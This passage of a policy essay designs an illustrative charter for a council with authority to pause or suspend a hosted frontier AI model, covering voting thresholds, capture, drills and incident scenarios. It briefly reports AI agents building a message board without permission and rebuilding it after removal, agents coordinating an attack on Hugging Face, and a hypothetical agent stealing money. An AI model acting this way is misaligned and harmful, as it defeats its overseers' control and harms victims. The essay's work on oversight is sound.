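They target diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. As an invented example, suppose a person who knew the decision was theirs alone would raise the alarm half the time, but each of twelve people who expected someone else to do it would raise it only 5% of the time. The chance that at least one of the twelve would raise it is 46%, slightly lower than for one person alone. Real groups may do better. Perez cites a study of security camera footage from several countries in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. But people can see a fight, whereas a council member looking at an ambiguous alert may reasonably assume that a colleague understands it better.

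A named person is also easier to capture, meaning to bring under the influence of those they are supposed to control. An employer can threaten to dismiss them, and a criminal or a government needs to pressure only one person. To prevent threats of dismissal, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the outside supervisor with shutdown authority would not report to the company's chief executive and would be paid from a fund to which all the participating companies contributed. They mention Enron, which paid millions to the auditor that signed its accounts. They still accept that supervisors would depend on the companies for access and expertise, and that many would have worked for one or would hope to.

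A council is harder to capture by influencing members one at a time, but that offers little protection if most of them come from the same few companies or hope to work there.

Personal blame can also distort decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare the danger to a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. Someone who wrongly withdraws a model from hundreds of millions of people faces criticism that day, but would usually get away with ignoring a warning, since most warnings come to nothing. A named person might therefore wait too long, at least until the first disaster. Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge the decision by whether it was reasonable on the evidence available, not by how it turned out, but they admit that this only reduces the problem.

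They don't insist that one person act alone. They favour requiring two keys for irreversible decisions, and they admire the rule at rocket launches that a single "no-go" holds the countdown. They mainly want somebody to answer for the result, which is compatible with a signature threshold. Arbitrum's records don't show whether a member who didn't sign had objected or was away. A council could require every member to give a reason under their own name, and make one person answerable for putting each warning before the others in time.

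## A worked charter for an AI shutdown council

The charter below is an illustration, and no one has proposed it. It gives a mixed council of eight people authority over one developer's hosted frontier model (one of the most capable models in use). Earlier findings support some of its clauses, and the others are matters of judgement.

### Three levels of authority

| Level | Who decides | What they can order |
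|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2 of 8 members | Slow or pause the model for up to 72 hours, once per incident |
| Suspension | 6 of 8 members | Take the model offline for up to 30 days, with published reasons |
| Anything longer | A court or legislature | Whatever the law allows |

Slowing the model can mean limiting how many requests it handles or switching off one use, such as finding software flaws.

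ZKsync's council is the closest precedent, with a low threshold for a short stop and a high one for a long stop. Lido has also set two thresholds for the same group. According to Lido, three of six committee members could pause withdrawals for 11 days. Under *LIP-28*, five of the same six can extend a pause during certain governance disputes. The threshold is higher because the effect lasts longer and the decision is less urgent.

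If each member has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that enough fail to order a wrongful stop is 18.7% for a pause and 0.0023% for a suspension. The charter accepts the high figure for a pause on the judgement that a dangerous model could do more harm in a night than a short outage would. To reduce the risk, the two members who order a pause must come from different kinds of organisation.

Lido also offers a way to choose the time limits. *GateSeal Renewal for 2025-2026* describes a rule that a pause should last twice as long as the DAO needs to react, plus one day. Lido's votes take five days, so the rule gives an 11-day pause. If the full AI council needs one day to examine the evidence and vote, the same rule gives 72 hours. A 30-day suspension would, by this rule, give a court about two weeks to decide, though few legislatures could act that quickly. It would also be longer than the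 18 days Anthropic and the government took to settle in June.

Two members might try to prolong a pause by describing one incident as several. *CircuitBreaker*, a 2026 proposal on Lido's forum, addresses a similar problem. A committee that pauses a contract loses its power over that contract until the DAO restores it. The charter likewise bars both signers from starting another pause until six members reinstate them. Four pairs could still abuse the power in turn, but for at most 12 days in total.

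Any five members can end a pause or suspension early. The threshold of five is a judgement. The council cannot change the model's weights, read user data or order a release. The limit on weights is based on the record of blockchain councils, whose upgrade powers let them do almost anything. The other two limits are judgements about privacy and about who should be responsible for releasing a model.

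### Seats, pay and conflicts of interest

The developer, its home government and a foreign government each hold one seat. The other seats go to two independent evaluators from separate organisations, a security specialist, a representative of hospitals and other critical users, and a retired judge. This mix responds to the finding that members who share an employer or source of information tend to fail together, though the exact split is a judgement. A foreign government is included because Europeans lost access to Fable without having a say.

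Any three members can block a suspension, and the developer, its government and its critical users may all want the model to keep running. Members with a personal stake must stand aside, but a suspension always needs six votes, so standing aside has the same effect as voting no. Every seat therefore has an alternate from another organisation, except the developer's, which is meant to represent an interested party.

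Rosenbacke and colleagues want people who challenge a decision to have pay and promotion that don't depend on whether it goes ahead. The charter therefore pays members from a levy on all large developers. It also bars them, except the developer's own representative, from working for a large developer during their term and for two years afterwards. The two-year period is a judgement. The ZKsync Security Council proposed paying members $3,000 a month to be available within six hours, and has separately requested $1,108,000 to cover a year. An AI council would probably cost more because it needs evaluators on call.

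### Evidence and signatures

To order a pause, two members must write down what harm they fear, why a pause would reduce it and how the pause would affect the people who depend on the model. A suspension also requires outside testers to confirm the fault. The earlier comparison of the disruption a stop causes with the harm it prevents supports requiring stronger evidence for a longer stop, but the specific requirements here are a judgement.

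For jailbreaks, the charter uses four criteria from Anthropic: how much the technique adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The results depend on timing. In an example from Anthropic reported by SecurityBrief UK, a model that could find the famous software flaw Log4Shell would have given attackers a major advantage before the flaw was disclosed, but would give them none today because ordinary scanners can find it too.

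Anthropic drafted the criteria with other companies that have a stake in the results, so the charter has independent evaluators do the scoring. The criteria don't cover agents that cause harm on their own. For those, the council needs evidence of actual or attempted harm, which is stricter than what most of the AI Kill Switch Act's definitions require.

Members must also be able to see what they are signing. The theft at Bybit succeeded because signers couldn't tell what they were approving. *ZIP-2 — Security Council Response Time Test-Run* describes a December 2024 drill in which ZKsync's council collected five signatures within 25 minutes. *Renew GateSeal for the Withdrawal Queue and Validator Exit Bus Oracle* reports that a Lido committee went from alert to pause in just under 25 minutes. Both groups were quick, but ZKsync's web app had trouble displaying signatures, and Lido's test interface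 didn't properly decode the transaction.

Each order is therefore a short standard form that names the model, the action, and the start and end times. Members check it on a second device running different software. Approvals for a pause expire after an hour and those for a suspension after a day, so nobody can collect approvals in advance and use them much later, as the Drift thieves did. The principle comes from those thefts, but the exact times are a judgement.

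### Carrying out an order

The developer's engineers on duty check the signatures and have 30 minutes to stop the model. If they don't confirm that they have stopped it, the cloud company that runs the servers cuts off access. All the firms involved agree to this plan before the model's release. As Perez recommends, no AI agent can decide whether an order applies to it or disable the means of enforcing it. The cloud company's backup role is based on the finding that several firms control different parts of an AI system, while the 30-minute limit is a judgement.

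Hospitals and other critical users register in advance. During a stop, their requests go to an older model, as already happens with requests that Fable's filters block. The older model may have the same fault, so Perez would also require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an AI interruption, such as sorting emergency patients or authorising payments. The charter includes the same requirement and leaves regulators in each industry to decide the minimum.

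The developer must preserve the weights, logs and agent instructions in a copy that no agent can reach. The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar requirement for weights and operating data. Preservation is urgent because retention periods can be short. In June, Anthropic required 30-day retention of Fable customers' data. If it deleted the data after 30 days, evidence from before a 30-day suspension could disappear before the suspension ended. Council members can't read this data, but a court-appointed examiner can. This rule is a judgement about how to balance privacy with the needs of an investigation.

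### Conditions for resuming service

As in Perez's plan, a suspension order must specify the fault, the test a repair has to pass, and an outside evaluator who will certify the result. The evaluator can't be a council member, and the council can't add unrelated conditions later. Otherwise the council could control the model's design by refusing to let the model return to service.

Critical users get the model back first. It then handles 5% of ordinary traffic for a week before everyone regains access. Anthropic's models also came back in stages. The 5% figure is a judgement, but watching a repaired system for several days can catch problems that a single check on the day of the repair would miss. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI wiped a message board its agents had built without permission, and the agents built another within days of the tests restarting.

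If the 30 days run out and no court has extended the order, the developer can restart the model even if the repair has not passed. ZKsync's freezes have had a similar safeguard against neglect, since OpenZeppelin (2024) found that anyone could lift one once its time was up. For an AI model, this rule carries the risk that the model might return to service with a dangerous fault because a court was slow.

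### Compensation, drills and renewal

The levy pays for a fund that compensates registered critical users for the extra costs of any stop, whether or not it was justified. The fund compensates the developer only if an arbitrator finds that the members lacked the required evidence, and only up to a cap. A developer that earns $10 billion a year from the model would lose about $820 million in a 30-day suspension, more than a modest levy could cover. The fund also pays members' legal costs unless they acted dishonestly, so they don't have to rely on an indemnity from a company that benefits from their decision. These payment rules are based entirely on judgement because there is no record of compensation for AI shutdowns to learn from.

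The council holds four drills a year, two of them unannounced, and at least one includes a request that members should refuse. Once a year, the developer pauses the model for 1% of users, because Rosenbacke and colleagues consider a stop authority that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". Under *CircuitBreaker*, a committee loses its power unless it periodically proves that it can still act, initially at least once a year. Applying that rule to the whole AI council could leave nobody to order a pause, so instead a member who misses two drills in a row is replaced by their alternate.

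After each drill or real order, the council publishes its response times and any mistakes, as Lewellen's guide recommends. How many drills to require is a judgement, but both blockchain drills revealed problems that members might otherwise have discovered in an emergency.

The council's mandate lapses after two years unless the legislature renews it. In the discussion of *CircuitBreaker*, a contributor argued that an emergency power is justified "as long as the protocol can fail faster than governance can respond". The legislature would likewise ask whether the model can fail faster than the courts can respond. It would also consider how quickly members responded and how many of their orders stood up to independent review.

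The charter adapts a rule from the blockchain Cardano to discourage people from letting the council's mandate lapse. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (Talmon and Elem, 2026) describes the original rule: if voters remove the Constitutional Committee, proposals that need its approval must wait until there is a new one. Under the charter, a lapse leaves the current model running but prevents the developer from deploying a more capable one until the legislature renews or replaces the council. This gives the developer a reason to support renewal, but it also lets the legislature hold up new models by doing nothing, so both this rule and the two-year term are debatable judgements.

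### A disputed weakness in the safeguards

Suppose a partner company gets past the model's safeguards, as in June 2026, and the developer and the government disagree about how serious the problem is.

| Time after the report | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 hours | The partner sends its findings to the developer and all eight members |
| 2 hours | The home government's member and the security specialist order a 72-hour halt to cybersecurity requests |
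| 2½ hours | The developer sends those requests to an older model, and other uses continue |
| 4 to 30 hours | Evaluators test the technique on this model and weaker ones, and get the same results from both |
| 48 hours | Only four members vote for a suspension |
| 74½ hours | The halt expires |

Most users would notice little. In June, by contrast, Anthropic had to withdraw both models from all users after receiving what it described as only verbal evidence.

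The charter works less well if the government is right but its best evidence is secret. Members without security clearance couldn't examine that evidence, and two members couldn't order another pause for the same incident. A repair might also take much longer than 72 hours, as it did in June. If the government lost the vote, the council couldn't stop it from using export law again.

### Two deceived members

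At 2 a.m., criminals posing as a hospital's security team send two members forged logs of an AI agent attacking the hospital. Both members sign a pause by 2:25. Checking the order on a second device doesn't expose the fraud, because the order itself is accurate and only the reason for it is false. By 2:55 the developer has stopped the model. Registered hospitals switch to the older model, but ordinary users have no service.

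The other six members receive an alert at 3 a.m. At 5 a.m. an evaluator calls the hospital, using a number from the council's own directory, and learns there was no attack. By 8:30 five members have signed to end the pause, and the model is back by 9. Users have lost about six hours of service. Unlike at Drift, two deceived members can't move money or change the model. They also can't block a suspension that all six other members support.

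Ending the pause could take much longer. If the two deceived members won't admit their mistake, five of the other six have to sign. If each of the six has a 30% chance of being unreachable, there is only a 42% chance of reaching at least five in the first round of calls. Requiring all six would reduce that to 12%. In the worst case, the model stays offline for the full 72 hours.

Even a short outage may help the criminals, perhaps because a company they plan to rob uses the model to detect intruders. A better charter would require someone to call the supposed victim before the second signature. That might delay a real pause by ten minutes, and members would need permission to go ahead if nobody answered.

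### An agent doing damage within minutes

Suppose a customer's agent starts breaking into companies and transferring their money. The council can't respond quickly enough, so the charter also requires the developer to run software that cuts off an account when it shows a known pattern of attack. The account reopens after an hour unless two council members confirm the cutoff. The idea comes from Lewellen's guide, and Rosenbacke and colleagues point to a precedent in stock exchanges, which halt trading at levels they set in advance. The charter limits the software to single accounts, a judgement call meant to keep one false alarm from stopping the model for everyone.

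| Time after the attack starts | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | The software cuts off the account, but the agent's program continues through another customer's stolen account |
| 12 minutes | The agent has transferred much of the money |
| 30 minutes | Two members sign a pause |
| 1 hour | The developer has stopped the model, but transfers already scheduled continue |
| 1 to 6 hours | Cloud companies shut down the agent's programs, and victims cancel stolen passwords |
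| 60 hours | Six members vote for a suspension while the developer repairs the fault |

The council helps contain this attack, but most of the early damage happens before it acts. Perez suggests delaying an agent's most harmful irreversible actions, for example by holding a transfer before it settles or keeping deleted files recoverable. The charter makes such delays a condition of using the model for large payments or essential records. Honest customers would have to wait too, so deciding how large a payment should trigger a delay is another judgement.

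The council also can't stop a model until someone knows which one is responsible, which was the difficulty when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. That attack was too large for cutting off one account to help much. According to Perez, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents joined the attack. Perez points out that someone could also have stopped them at their shared message channel, but no law in the survey covers it.

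### Objections and what different numbers would change

If the council is too slow, faster detection would help more than letting one member order a pause or making members easier to reach. Judging by the drills, letting one member order a pause would save only a few minutes, and it would raise the chance of having enough failed members to order a wrongful pause from 18.7% to 57%. Even if each member had a 30% chance of being unreachable, fewer than two would answer only about 0.13% of the time. Extending the pause from 72 hours to a week would give investigators more time, but two deceived members could then take the model offline for a week.

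Captured members could block a necessary suspension or order a wrongful one. If the threshold for a suspension fell from six votes to five, the developer, its government and its critical users could no longer block one alone, but the chance of having enough failed members to order a wrongful suspension would rise from 0.0023% to 0.04%. Raising the threshold to seven would make a wrongful suspension less likely but let any two members block a necessary one. Cutting the length of a suspension from 30 days to 14 would limit the harm a captured council could do, but in June it would have ended the suspension before the two sides agreed on a repair.

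No choice of numbers can give the council a legal basis. A developer could agree by contract to obey the council, but the contract wouldn't bind the government or a cloud company that hadn't signed it. Rozenshtein argues that if the US government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must set standards and a process. Developers might accept a 72-hour pause by contract more readily than a 30-day suspension. But a longer order gives a court time to intervene, while a 72-hour pause would usually end before a court could rule on it, so council members might face no review until after the damage was done.

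The council also can't stop copies of a downloadable model, whatever its thresholds. Time limits still matter, because few businesses would rebuild their software around a downloaded model during a three-day pause, but many might during a 30-day suspension. The council would then have no influence over how those businesses used the downloaded model. As downloadable models improve, fewer jailbreaks of the hosted model will let attackers do anything they couldn't already do with a downloaded one, so fewer will justify a suspension. The council would then be useful mainly against attacks that need more computing power than most people with a downloaded copy can afford.
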